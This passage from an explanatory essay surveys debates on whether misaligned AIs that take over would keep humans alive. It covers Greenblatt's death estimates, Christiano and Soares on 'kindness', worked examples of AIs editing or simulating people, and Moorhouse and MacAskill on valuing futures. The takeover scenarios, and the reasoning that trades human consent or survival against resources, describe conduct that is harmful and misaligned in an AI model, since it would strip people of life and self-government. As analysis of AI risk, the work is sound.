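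They conclude that it might make little difference whether an extremely rich state gave away 0.1 per cent of its income or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something. They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and slightly about animals. At low incomes the planner allows factory farming, but if the economy grows enough, even a slight concern for animals leads the planner to pass a law that discourages it.

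The planner's change of mind depends on the value of cheap meat falling as people get richer, as a logarithmic value does. The aim also covers only values that compete with stronger ones for limited resources and face no direct opposition. It's not clear that it covers people who might build a rival superintelligence, because an AI could object to them for reasons unrelated to the sunlight they use. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people secure the aim, either by letting many actors shape the future or by making sure that any single dominant actor is at least slightly generous.

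### How many people would survive a takeover

In notes from 2025, Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He estimates that about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He counts drastically altering someone's mind without their consent as killing them.

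He considers three ways in which people could die. First, he gives industrial expansion about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction. This would happen mainly if the AIs had no motivation to keep people alive, or if they had a small one that was outweighed by something such as impatience or a race. Second, he puts the chance that AIs would actively want to kill many people, or do something just as bad to them, at about 8 per cent. Third, if industry hasn't already caused extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A very small motivation to spare people would do little against the second and third dangers.

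These numbers are rough, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort". In a comment under Soares's post, he first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent. He doesn't think moderate disagreements should change what anyone does, since people would lose power and most of the future even if everyone survived a takeover.

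In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin argues that the middle of the range is unlikely and expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He says people would fight back, so industry could kill them as a side effect only if they had lost all their power almost at once. If he is right, an outcome near the average of one half would rarely occur. AIs would give up little by sparing people, but this would also matter less in the early stages, when AIs still fighting for control would have to weigh the risk of defeat as well as the losses from delay.

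## Whether a small weight is placed on what people want

Sparing people would take a tiny share of an advanced AI's resources, but the AI would still need some reason to do it. In 2023 Christiano and Soares discussed on LessWrong how likely an AI is to have such a reason. They agree that a completely indifferent AI would probably kill everyone.

### Christiano's case for a small concern

Christiano uses "kindness", for want of a better word, to mean caring at least slightly about whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. Enjoying how cows look isn't kindness in this sense, because an agent that cared only about looks could replace the cows with prettier cow-shaped objects.

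Christiano measures kindness mainly by the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weak agents. This differs from a weight, because an AI that is "one trillionth kind" in his sense does use a trillionth of its resources to help them. His argument therefore assumes that the first units spent on people are worth more to the AI than the same units spent elsewhere.

He starts from humans, the one kind of intelligent mind we have observed. He thinks they would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, even though they also kill many of those creatures for food. Under *But why would the AI kill us?* he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, which makes a millionth about $100 million. He adds that most societies would spend far more than $100 a year on goals such as treating fictional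 characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

A much smaller share would be enough for the people now alive. About a quarter of the Sun's output is 10²⁶ watts, and a trillionth of that is 10¹⁴ watts, slightly more than eight billion people would use if they lived as Americans do today. Christiano concedes that at a trillionth the AI might store people's brains and run them later as simulations. He thinks nobody would have to die if the share were a billionth.

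Finally, he argues that the more varied and disorderly an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Suppose an AI has a million equally strong preferences, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being a concern for weak agents. If the chances are independent, the AI has about ten such concerns on average, and the chance that it has none is about one in 22,000. Even one would be a millionth of its preferences, which is a million times the share Christiano's argument requires.

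As with Yudkowsky's hundred pieces, the chances may not be independent, so the preferences may all lack concern for what people want. More varied preferences are also more likely to include unpleasant ones. A commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of enjoyment in its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, but he thought training gave it much less reason to develop spite than evolution gave people.

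He concludes that it would be striking to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than people. Training exerts almost no pressure against such a small amount of kindness, so he thinks the outcome depends on quirks of how minds form.

### Can one kind species tell us much?

The obvious weakness is that people are only one example. Every species might regard its own quirks as natural and expect to find them in other minds. Christiano answers that this would be a fair criticism of predicting that AIs will like art because people do, but that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it, so people did not choose the question because they happen to be kind.

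Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to many accidents of history. According to Christiano's summary, these include our need to trade favours, our use of empathy to model one another, and religion. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky gives evolved aliens perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being kind and AIs almost none. He replies that if ten separate factors each add some kindness, people are less likely to be an outlier than if one factor produced all of it, because high and low values tend to average out. He also lists comparable factors for AIs. Developers train them to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward them for appearing kind.

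Christiano finds one counterargument convincing. Evolution shaped people's motives while they were not very clever and had little time to remove kindness once they were, whereas training continues as an AI becomes more capable. But he thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

A takeover could kill people even if the AI placed a small weight on what they want, so Christiano's estimate of about 50 per cent that a takeover would kill billions isn't the probability that the AI is indifferent. He thinks indifference is a less likely cause of human extinction than the wars and takeover violence described earlier, or than an AI that wants something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

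### Pseudokindness

Soares calls the concern "pseudokindness", because he thinks "kindness" has too many other associations. He concedes that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI with some concern for weak agents would satisfy their preferences in that way.

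An AI could grant people wishes, for instance, but perhaps only the most careful people would use them without ruining themselves. The AI could act on what people say they want, on what their choices suggest, or on what they would want if they were wiser and better informed. Even satisfying a baby's preferences is hard, because the AI must decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares thinks a superintelligence could work out what people would consider the right answer, but might have no interest in acting on it.

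He also doubts that people are an example of pseudokindness. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wants. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines a planet whose inhabitants sincerely want a machine to turn them all into paperclips, including their children, and predicts that many people would demand violent intervention.

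Christiano thinks this makes the target look narrower than it is. Most people helping a weaker species would ask what it wanted, and would try something else if it saw their help as no better than murder. Respect for autonomy could keep people alive without any theory of what they would want after long reflection. Another participant suggested that an AI that was unsure how to help could simply leave people alone.

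Soares replied that people might endorse every step of a process and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving power to teenagers who might commit permanently to their foolish philosophies. This argument gives more reason to doubt that people would flourish than that they would survive, because leaving people alone would avoid most of these mistakes. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people alive but warp them. He remained sceptical that an AI would do right by them.

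Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks an AI might stop caring about what people want as it reflects on its values. People once cared about pleasing the spirits they believed made their crops grow, and stopped when they understood crops better, without feeling that they had betrayed their values. An AI might similarly come to regard "the preferences of existing weak agents" as a confused idea. Greenblatt found it implausible that most people would, on reflection, want to end the lives of others who wished to go on living. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid reflecting in ways that it could foresee would lead to results it would find horrifying.

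### Substitution by near neighbours

Soares argues that an agent can easily spend less than a trillionth of its resources on something if a similar option is slightly better. A person who values both fish and friendship might never pay to give fish exactly what they want, because the same money would buy a version of this that also satisfies the person's wish for friendship. An AI could likewise care about something close to people and never spend anything on people themselves.

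Under *But why would the AI kill us?* he says it is moderately likely that an AI will care slightly about something resembling people. But he doesn't count building an "optimized" copy of humanity as sparing people. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but might also remove the suffering of wild animals. The result might have forests and animals but work quite differently from nature today.

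*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, by Soares and Yudkowsky (If Anyone Builds It), applies the same reasoning to other motives that might seem to protect people. If an AI valued fascinating minds, it could use the same matter to build minds more fascinating than ours. If it valued its own history, a digital record or a preserved brain might serve as well as a living person. The more fascinating minds might take as many resources as keeping people would, while a record would take almost none.

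Christiano's definition is meant to exclude such substitutes, because a kind agent cares what the particular creatures that exist want. An AI that wanted as many interesting minds as possible would have no reason to prefer people to better candidates, but one that wanted to respect existing people couldn't do so by creating others. A commenter similarly argued that an AI that respected the boundaries of whoever already existed would leave octopus people alone as readily as humans, though it wouldn't create either.

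### A worked example of values that interact

The weighted sum used so far assumes that the AI divides its resources among its values and that each value depends only on its own share. But people can matter to several of an AI's values at once, so the AI has to choose what form people take as well as how many resources to devote to them.

Suppose people as they are now need 10 units of resources and score 100 points on the AI's concern for people. The AI also likes orderly behaviour. Editing people to be more orderly would add 5 points for orderliness but subtract 2 points of concern, because edited people are slightly less like the people the AI cares about. Running people as a simulation would need only 0.01 units of resources and would subtract 5 points of concern. The AI can combine the two changes.

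The AI's other aim gains 1 point per unit, so the AI loses 1 point from that aim for each unit it spends on people. The last column covers an AI so rich that its other aim gains almost nothing from extra units, as happens with a logarithmic aim.

| Form | Units used | Concern for people | Taste for order | Total if a unit is worth 1 point | Total if units are abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People as they are | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
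| Edited people | 10 | 98 | 5 | 93 | 103 |
| Simulated people | 0.01 | 95 | 0 | 94.99 | 95 |
| Edited and simulated people | 0.01 | 93 | 5 | 97.99 | 98 |

If the AI could only choose between keeping people as they are and having no people, it would keep them, because they produce ten times the value that their 10 units of resources would produce elsewhere. With all four options, it chooses the edited simulation. When resources are abundant, it no longer gains by running people on fewer resources, so it gives them their full 10 units, but it still edits them.

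Wealth therefore protects people from being replaced by substitutes that take fewer resources, but not by substitutes that better satisfy the AI's other values. In the last column, people have all their material needs met, and the AI changes them because it prefers the changed version.

In symbols, let s be the form that people take and c(s) the resources that form uses. The objective is then

U = wₕ·v(s) + wₐ·a(s) + wₒ·g(R − c(s)),

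where v is the concern for people, a is the taste for order and g is the other aim. The three terms still add up, but v and a now depend on the same people. No division of R into one amount for each value can describe the choice, so the earlier rule of equal marginal values cannot settle it.

What matters is how sharply the concern distinguishes people as they are from the nearest alternative. The AI prefers people as they are to another form s′ if

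wₕ·(v(people as they are) − v(s′)) > D,

where D is what the AI's other values gain from s′, including what it saves in resources. Edited people lose only 2 points of concern and gain 5 from the taste for order, so the weight on people would have to be more than two and a half times as large before the AI left them unedited. If the concern counted edited people as equally good, no weight would be large enough.

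Suppose instead that people refuse both editing and simulation, and that the concern gives no points to any form they refuse. The AI would then leave people as they are even if the weight fell to about 0.15 times its original size. A concern that respects refusal can therefore protect people with about a seventeenth of the weight that a concern for things resembling them would need. Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about which of these two concerns an AI would have.

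### When every human value is present

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Soares and Yudkowsky describe what an AI with partly loaded human values could be like, as opposed to one that has them all but gives some a low weight. It might have something like curiosity and something like an interest in conservation. It could then pursue an alien version of curiosity while preserving a version of humanity it had edited to suit itself, even though people might have taken these drives as signs of good character. They also reject the idea that an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time must be 95 per cent good, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour in training.

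They give several examples of how a small preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. The AI might grant unlimited wishes until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s. It might count nematodes as people and, because they are the most numerous animals, build a paradise for them. Or it might run everyone in a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master the system became its permanent dictator.

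These examples are much weaker objections to a reweighted objective. An AI that held every human value would also hold the values that make these outcomes repellent to us, including those about freedom, cruelty and what counts as a person. A low weight wouldn't make it count nematodes as people.

Soares and Yudkowsky's point that preferences are "not all independent" still applies when every value is present, because human values already interact. For example, people who love nature may want to remove the parasites that eat children's eyes. In the worked example, the taste for order could be an ordinary human liking for harmony. If the AI gave it three times the weight, editing would score 15 points instead of 5, and the weight on people would have to be more than seven and a half times as large to prevent the editing.

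Abundance can help if the competing value is satiable. An AI that wanted a certain amount of beauty in the universe could satisfy that wish with art on distant planets, and making people more beautiful would then add almost nothing. But it could satisfy a wish for these particular people to be kinder or more devout only by changing them. People have many such wishes about one another, and an AI with reweighted human values would have them too.

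People often treat consent as a limit on what they may do, however much they would like the result. If an AI treated consent the same way, no gain in harmony would justify editing people without their agreement. But if training turned consent into one more quantity to trade off, giving it a low weight could be disastrous. An AI can therefore have values with the right names and reasonable weights and still combine them wrongly.

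Soares and Yudkowsky also think developers could in principle build an AI that tries to do what people mean, without listing every human desire and its weight. The AI would need a correct idea of who people are and what they are trying to do. Soares and Yudkowsky consider building such an AI easier than solving moral philosophy but far beyond what current training methods can reliably achieve.

### Shares of resources and slight preferences

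Participants in a 2024 discussion on LessWrong considered whether a small concern for people could survive competition between AIs. One argued that AIs better at seizing resources would produce more successors, so tiny concerns for people would wear away over the generations. Others answered that a patient AI could pursue power first and act on its concern later, so the concern would hardly slow it down. Acting later would help people only if they were still alive by then, which is less likely if the AIs race without coordinating.

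They also disagreed about whether language models make kindness more likely. A model trained on human writing starts out imitating people with roughly the full range of human kindness, and further training to be helpful may make it kinder. But a model can write kind sentences without preferring kindness, and developers keep training it after it has learned to imitate people.

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive at perhaps 85 per cent, counting both its own preferences and deals with others who care about people. He put the chance that such a motivation would be too weak at about 20 per cent, leaving roughly a 70 per cent chance that it exists and is strong enough. A reader commenting on the notes put the chance that training gives an AI a suitable concern at about 1 per cent. The reader expected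 that aligning an AI well enough to produce this concern would also prevent a takeover.

Another commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than making apples 1 per cent of their shopping. Similarly, if the AI's aim is linear, preserving Earth might lose to a single extra galaxy, even if that galaxy were a billionth of what the AI could reach.

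Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of its resources for people's survival even after learning how much it could do with those resources. He thinks this is natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter agreed that such caring describes some human behaviour but thought it a poor fit for a typical AI trained by trial and error.

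A third participant described two other ways an AI could care about people and still abandon them. It might want to give a small share of its resources to so many things that the total was too large. Or it might judge each block of resources separately and always find a use it liked slightly better than saving people. This participant doubted that the probability of the AI being nice in the way Greenblatt needed was above about 25 per cent, and personally put it much lower.

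Later in that discussion, Redwood Research's Greenblatt put the chance that an AI's own preferences would lead it to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive at about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at 75 per cent, provided that the AI cared about such deals and nobody offered it more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84 per cent, close to his original 85 per cent. But he accepts that they are correlated, because both are more likely if kindness is common among intelligent minds, so the combined chance on these assumptions is lower. He also raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, to about 35 per cent.

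In 2026 Levin returned to Greenblatt's notes and suggested that some misaligned AIs might not weigh people against galaxies. For example, a physics experiment could completely change how an AI understands the world and leave it determined to kill everyone, even if that meant great losses and risks for itself. A small weight on people would then offer little protection, because the AI might no longer have the objective that included that weight. Levin expected about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs took over, compared with about half in Greenblatt's original notes.

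## When several values are insatiable

Suppose an AI cares enough about people to make sure that everyone now alive lives well. This takes a tiny share of its resources, so its other values determine what happens to the surplus. Some human values could absorb all of it. People who want as many happy lives as possible, or as much knowledge as possible, could always use another star. If an AI holds several values like these, their weights determine how it uses nearly all of the reachable universe.

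### One linear value takes the surplus

Suppose an AI has surplus resources and two linear values, happy life and knowledge, with weights w₁ and w₂. One unit of resources produces either b₁ units of happy life or b₂ units of knowledge. A unit spent on happy life always adds w₁·b₁ to the AI's objective, and a unit spent on knowledge always adds w₂·b₂. The AI therefore spends the whole surplus on the value with the larger product.

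If happy lives and knowledge are equally easy to produce and their weights are 0.51 and 0.49, happy lives get the whole surplus. If the weights were swapped, knowledge would get it all. Technology can have the same effect. At the original weights, a 5 per cent improvement in the AI's methods of producing knowledge would move the whole surplus to knowledge.

If the weight on people's basic needs stays the same, the swap doesn't change how much goes to them, because the best alternative use of a unit adds 0.51 both before and after.

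The reversal is much gentler if both values have diminishing returns. Suppose each is worth y^p when it receives y units, with p between 0 and 1. The best split then divides the units in the ratio (w₁/w₂)^(1/(1−p)). The table gives the result for several choices of p, and for logarithmic returns.

| Shape of both values | Share for happy lives at 51:49 | Share at 49:51 | Surplus that changes use |
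|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 51% | 49% | 2% |
| Square root (p = 0.5) | 52% | 48% | 4% |
| p = 0.9 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| p = 0.99 | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| Linear | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A value that is only slightly less than linear still behaves almost like a linear one. The shapes of the values also matter when they differ within one objective. If a logarithmic value has a weight of 100 and a linear value has a weight of 1, the logarithmic value gets about 100 units whether the surplus is a thousand units or a trillion. The logarithmic value has no ceiling, but it behaves much like a satiable one when combined with a linear value.

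Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies similar reasoning to very rich people. They expect most cosmic resources to go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, which need not be admirable. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't by itself make people more generous. An AI that copied human weights exactly might therefore also spend the surplus on something most people would regret.

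### How much a changed winner costs

Changing the weights from 51:49 to 49:51 redirects all the resources, but someone who holds both values at 51:49 loses only about 4 per cent, because they value each unit at 0.49 instead of 0.51. The change could reverse the allocation only because they value the two uses almost equally.

More generally, suppose each of the AI's weights is within a factor m of the person's. The AI can then overrate its favourite use by at most a factor of m and underrate the person's favourite by at most the same factor, so its choice is worth at least 1/m² as much as the person's favourite. That minimum is about 83 per cent if the weights are within 10 per cent or so (m = 1.1), 25 per cent if they are within a factor of 2, and 1 per cent if they are within a factor of 10.

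That bound does not protect anyone who gives one of the values no weight. For someone who cares about happy lives but not knowledge, the swap turns the best possible future into an almost empty one. A reweighting that is a minor loss to one person can therefore be a total loss to another.

The reversal can also disappear if the same resources serve both values. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might compromise on a society of beings that are both blissful and wise. If a unit of resources spent on this hybrid society produces more than 51 per cent of the value it would produce, by each standard, if spent entirely on that standard, an AI would choose the hybrid whether it weighted the two values 51:49 or 49:51.

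Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids would help much where values are linear and the best use of resources for each is very specific. They also point out that similar values may be the hardest to combine. Two people who think worship matters most but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act can worship both gods. Two people who agree that only happiness matters could still disagree about which minds and experiences produce the most of it per unit. So an item such as "happy lives" on a list of human values covers many competing linear values, and the AI's weights on those could be wrong too.

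### No easy eutopia

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) provides a scale that can be used to value a future in which everyone alive lives well and the surplus serves something else. Extinction has a value of 0, and the "best feasible future", which is about as good as things could get with exceptional luck, has a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. The paper calls any future above 0.5 "mostly great".

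Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it. These people are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future scores far below 1 on most plausible moral views, which they call "fussy", although many people would score it close to 1.

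Linear views are the clearest case. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way but made no good use of the others would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. On a linear view, a one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is worth twenty times as much as the certainty of that society. *No Easy Eutopia* adds in a footnote that someone could hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to take it, for instance because it risks other people's lives.

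Filling the galaxies isn't enough on a linear view, because the resources also have to go to nearly the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best uses are far better than the rest, much as a few cities are far larger than most. In one survey they cite, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. MacAskill is less committed in a later paper with Guive Assadi, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They ask whether you would give up ten years as good as your best experiences for three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years worth nothing to you. Most of us would hesitate, which suggests we don't think the best possible experiences are a thousand times better than the best we've had. They remain agnostic, since human brains didn't evolve to reach the highest possible joy.

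Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider that the value of a future might be a product of separate factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

If someone judges outcomes by the product of several values, whether the AI weights them 51:49 or 49:51 matters less than how it combines them. An AI that adds up linear values puts all its resources into one and leaves the others at zero, so the product is zero whichever one it chooses. An AI that multiplies the values, with the weights as exponents, in effect maximizes a weighted sum of their logarithms, so it divides its resources roughly in proportion to the weights. A shift of two points then hardly changes the result.

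### When value has a ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that whether a ceiling on value avoids these conclusions depends on what the ceiling covers. It might avoid them because, if a single thriving solar system already achieves most of the value there could ever be, it hardly matters who gets the other stars.

Suppose a value has a ceiling that applies to the total across the whole universe. The universe is vast and probably contains many other civilisations, so people and their AI can change that total only slightly. A small stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so the value should behave as if it were linear.

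This argument works for some curves. Let the total value be X/(X + 10), where X is the amount of good in the universe, and suppose other civilisations already supply a million units. If people add 100 units, their addition is worth 1.9999 times as much as if they add 50. But with the saturating curve 1 − e^(−X/10), it is worth only 1.007 times as much, however much good exists elsewhere, because the good elsewhere scales down the value of both additions by the same factor. The hyperbolic tangent, which MacAskill and Assadi use as their example of a bounded view, flattens in much the same way. The argument therefore works only if the ceiling is very high or the curve approaches it very slowly.

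The ceiling could instead cover only the difference that people make to the universe. If that ceiling is low, one thriving solar system can come close to it. This fits a common intuition. MacAskill and Assadi can't think of any future so good that they would give up a certain common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of it and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. But such a view can, oddly, favour one option over another that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value.

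Such a view can combine goods and bads in two ways. It can subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to the remainder, or it can apply a ceiling or floor to the goods and the bads separately and then add the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second method more natural, and their most surprising result is that it makes the view extremely demanding.

To see why, suppose one star system of happy lives is enough to reach half of the ceiling, and that suffering counts against a future as strongly as happiness counts in its favour. A civilisation now fills all 10²² star systems within reach, and one of them contains only misery. The goods are practically at their ceiling, worth 1. The bads amount to a star system's worth, which is already halfway to the floor, so they subtract 0.5. The total is 0.5, and the future is no longer mostly great. In Forethought's *Better Futures*,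 the series that contains the essay, the threshold is therefore one resource in 10²². Applied to global wealth of $400 trillion, that fraction is about four millionths of a cent. (The authors' own footnote has a ten-millionth of a cent, which would be nearer the mark in dollars.)

The next table applies this to an AI that looks after everyone now alive. The assumptions are that x star systems of goods have a value of 1 − 2^(−x), that x star systems of bads have a value of −(1 − 2^(−x)), and that the people the AI looks after provide one star system's worth of good.

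| What the surplus serves | Linear view | Low ceiling, bads subtracted first | Low ceiling, goods and bads counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Happy lives, except for one star system of misery | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.5 |
| Something harmless and worthless | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Something worthless, plus one star system of misery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A critic can treat the 0.5 in the second row as an argument against counting separately, because it makes an almost entirely happy universe no better than a coin toss between a perfect universe and extinction. The score falls to 0.25 with two star systems of misery and to about 0.001 with ten.

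Moorhouse and MacAskill think subtracting misery from happiness first has a worse problem. If happiness and misery balanced exactly across millions of galaxies, the total would be zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make this future mostly great, although almost nothing about it would have changed.

MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that there is any limit to how bad a future can be, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. They argue that if good is capped at around the value of one happy solar system and misery isn't capped at all, even a one in 10²² chance that someone fills the universe with suffering would make humanity's survival bad on average. They use this against Bostrom's rule of thumb that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, such as extinction. If misery has no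 limit, promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do, even though a low ceiling on good might seem to support Bostrom's rule.

### Concerns about absence

Many human concerns are about what should never happen, such as the wish that no one anywhere suffers torture. A larger surplus makes this wish harder to satisfy, because every resource an AI puts to use creates another place where torture could happen. The wish looks like the most easily satisfied value because it takes almost nothing to satisfy in an empty universe, where nothing has to be built or supplied.

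Suppose the AI has a linear aim and a choice of two production methods. The fast method yields 1 point per unit of resources but creates one tortured mind for every thousand units, perhaps because the most efficient computations include suffering ones. The clean method yields 0.99 points per unit and harms nobody. Over a thousand units, the clean method yields 10 fewer points and avoids creating one tortured mind, so the AI chooses it if avoiding each tortured mind counts for more than 10 points.

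The size of the budget doesn't affect that choice, but the harm grows in proportion to the budget. If each case of torture counts for 9 points, the AI uses the fast method for everything, creating a thousand tortured minds with a million units and a billion with a trillion. Reweighting is also far more dangerous here than it is for a satiable need. Dividing the weight on people's needs by ten may reduce their satisfaction by less than one per cent, as in the earlier calculation. But if a case of torture went from counting for 50 points to counting for 5, the AI would go from never causing it to causing it everywhere.

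The result is stranger if the AI cares only about whether any torture happens, and a universe without torture is worth 10,000 points to it. Avoiding torture means giving up 0.01 points per unit, so the AI avoids it until it has a million units, when the loss reaches 10,000 points. Beyond that, it switches to the fast method, which involves torture. It then has no reason to limit the number of victims, because the first case already forfeits all 10,000 points. Growth therefore overrides a bounded concern that something be absent, whereas it usually does no harm to a bounded concern that people have enough to eat.

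If the AI's other aim is logarithmic, the danger largely disappears. Using a torture-free method that is 1 per cent less productive then lowers the AI's utility by only about 0.01 at any large budget, so even a small concern about torture is enough to make it choose that method. A strict rule against causing torture would also work, because the AI then wouldn't weigh victims against output.

A rule about the AI's own actions doesn't cover what others do with the surplus, though. If many independent groups settled 10²² star systems, and torture had only a one in 10¹⁸ chance of ever occurring in each, it would be expected in about 10,000 of them. To be 99 per cent sure that it occurred in none, the chance in each system would have to be below one in 10²⁴. Monitoring every system would take resources in proportion to the whole surplus, so preventing torture, which seemed to need no resources,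 could need more than any satiable value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways such harms could survive in a rich and free society. It might tolerate some suffering out of respect for autonomy, or treat digital minds as property. It might also fear moral error so much that it became overbearing and damaged everyone's freedom.

Forethought also discusses threats. If Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. Forethought concludes that even if people devoted only a small fraction of resources to carrying out threats, the harm could destroy most of the value of the future on views that weigh bad things heavily. Wanting something to be absent is therefore a liability for anyone who shares the universe with others willing to make such threats. An AI that controlled the whole surplus would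 have no one to threaten it, and would only have to choose its own methods carefully.

### Judging the resulting future

Someone who mainly wants the people now alive to survive and live well has good reason to welcome an AI that provides for those people and uses the stars for something else. Everyone they know would have food, medicine and company, and a distant galaxy full of machinery wouldn't make them any less happy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this made every earthly utopia a billion times smaller as a share of what was possible, but it made nobody's life worse.

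Moorhouse concedes much of this in his replies to readers in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He warns of a "missing mood" in measuring futures as fractions of the best one. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best may sound hollow, he says, but its joy and freedom would be real and could exceed everything people have achieved so far.

But providing for people isn't enough for a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live wherever they choose and nobody rules them from outside. An AI might feed eight billion people perfectly and never let them decide anything important. MacAskill and Assadi count it as an existential catastrophe if an AI takes power from humanity, creates a future of almost no value and keeps people alive as we have kept giant pandas. Self-government within the Solar System would take few resources, so an AI could allow it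 and keep the galaxies, but only if it cared about self-government as well as people's health and comfort.

On a linear view, each additional happy life matters as much as the ones before it. People who hold this view would see 10²² star systems of machinery as the loss of an enormous number of possible happy lives, a much greater loss than any figure about present lives can express. On this view, the loss is no smaller because the people who would have lived those lives will never exist. The fact that the AI holds all human values doesn't make up for the loss either, if it uses the surplus for a value that people with the linear view don't share.

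Other people would judge the surplus by the opposite standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from some environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives, settling the stars might be a catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve. Moorhouse also distinguishes "humanity forever" views, on which the future should remain recognisably human, from views that expect a great future to be radically different. People who hold the first kind of view might mourn a galaxy of blissful alien minds that someone with a linear concern for happiness would celebrate.

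Groups with different values don't always need the same resources. Forethought gives the example of a society in which most people would be content with common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, both get nearly the best future they can imagine. An AI with two such values in its objective could do the same without bargaining. It could not do this for two groups that both want everything, such as one that wants happy minds everywhere and one that wants every star left untouched.

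Another objection to measuring futures against the best one is that some moral views can't be put on a numerical scale, because they hold that certain outcomes aren't comparable or that outcomes have no impartial value. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such views may be reasonable but mostly set them aside. In the discussion thread, a reader named Rafael agreed that the best futures are a narrow target, but argued that if people will probably miss it, they should concentrate on moving steadily to somewhat better places. Moorhouse answered that he hopes the two approaches will mostly lead to the same actions, since avoiding extreme concentrations of power, for instance, seems wise under both.

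Many people are unsure which of these views is right, and Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the result then depends heavily on how the views are combined. In one example, they split their credence equally among an unbounded view, which gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, and two views with a ceiling, which each give it 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the unbounded view lowers the score without dominating it. But averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, an assumption they regard as arbitrary. The methods they find most plausible make that gap larger on the unbounded view, giving it more influence.

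They test the methods on two options. The cautious one has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with 5 per cent each for eutopia and extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, with 20 per cent for extinction and 10 per cent for dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the cautious option and rates the ambitious one as far worse than extinction. A method that gives each view's values the same spread favours the cautious option only slightly. A third method, which compares the views two at a time, makes the ambitious option look much better. The choice is similar to one between an AI that would reliably look after people but waste the stars, and one that might use the stars well or might cause extinction or dystopia. Each method could give a different answer there too.

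## Whether AI systems can be made satiable

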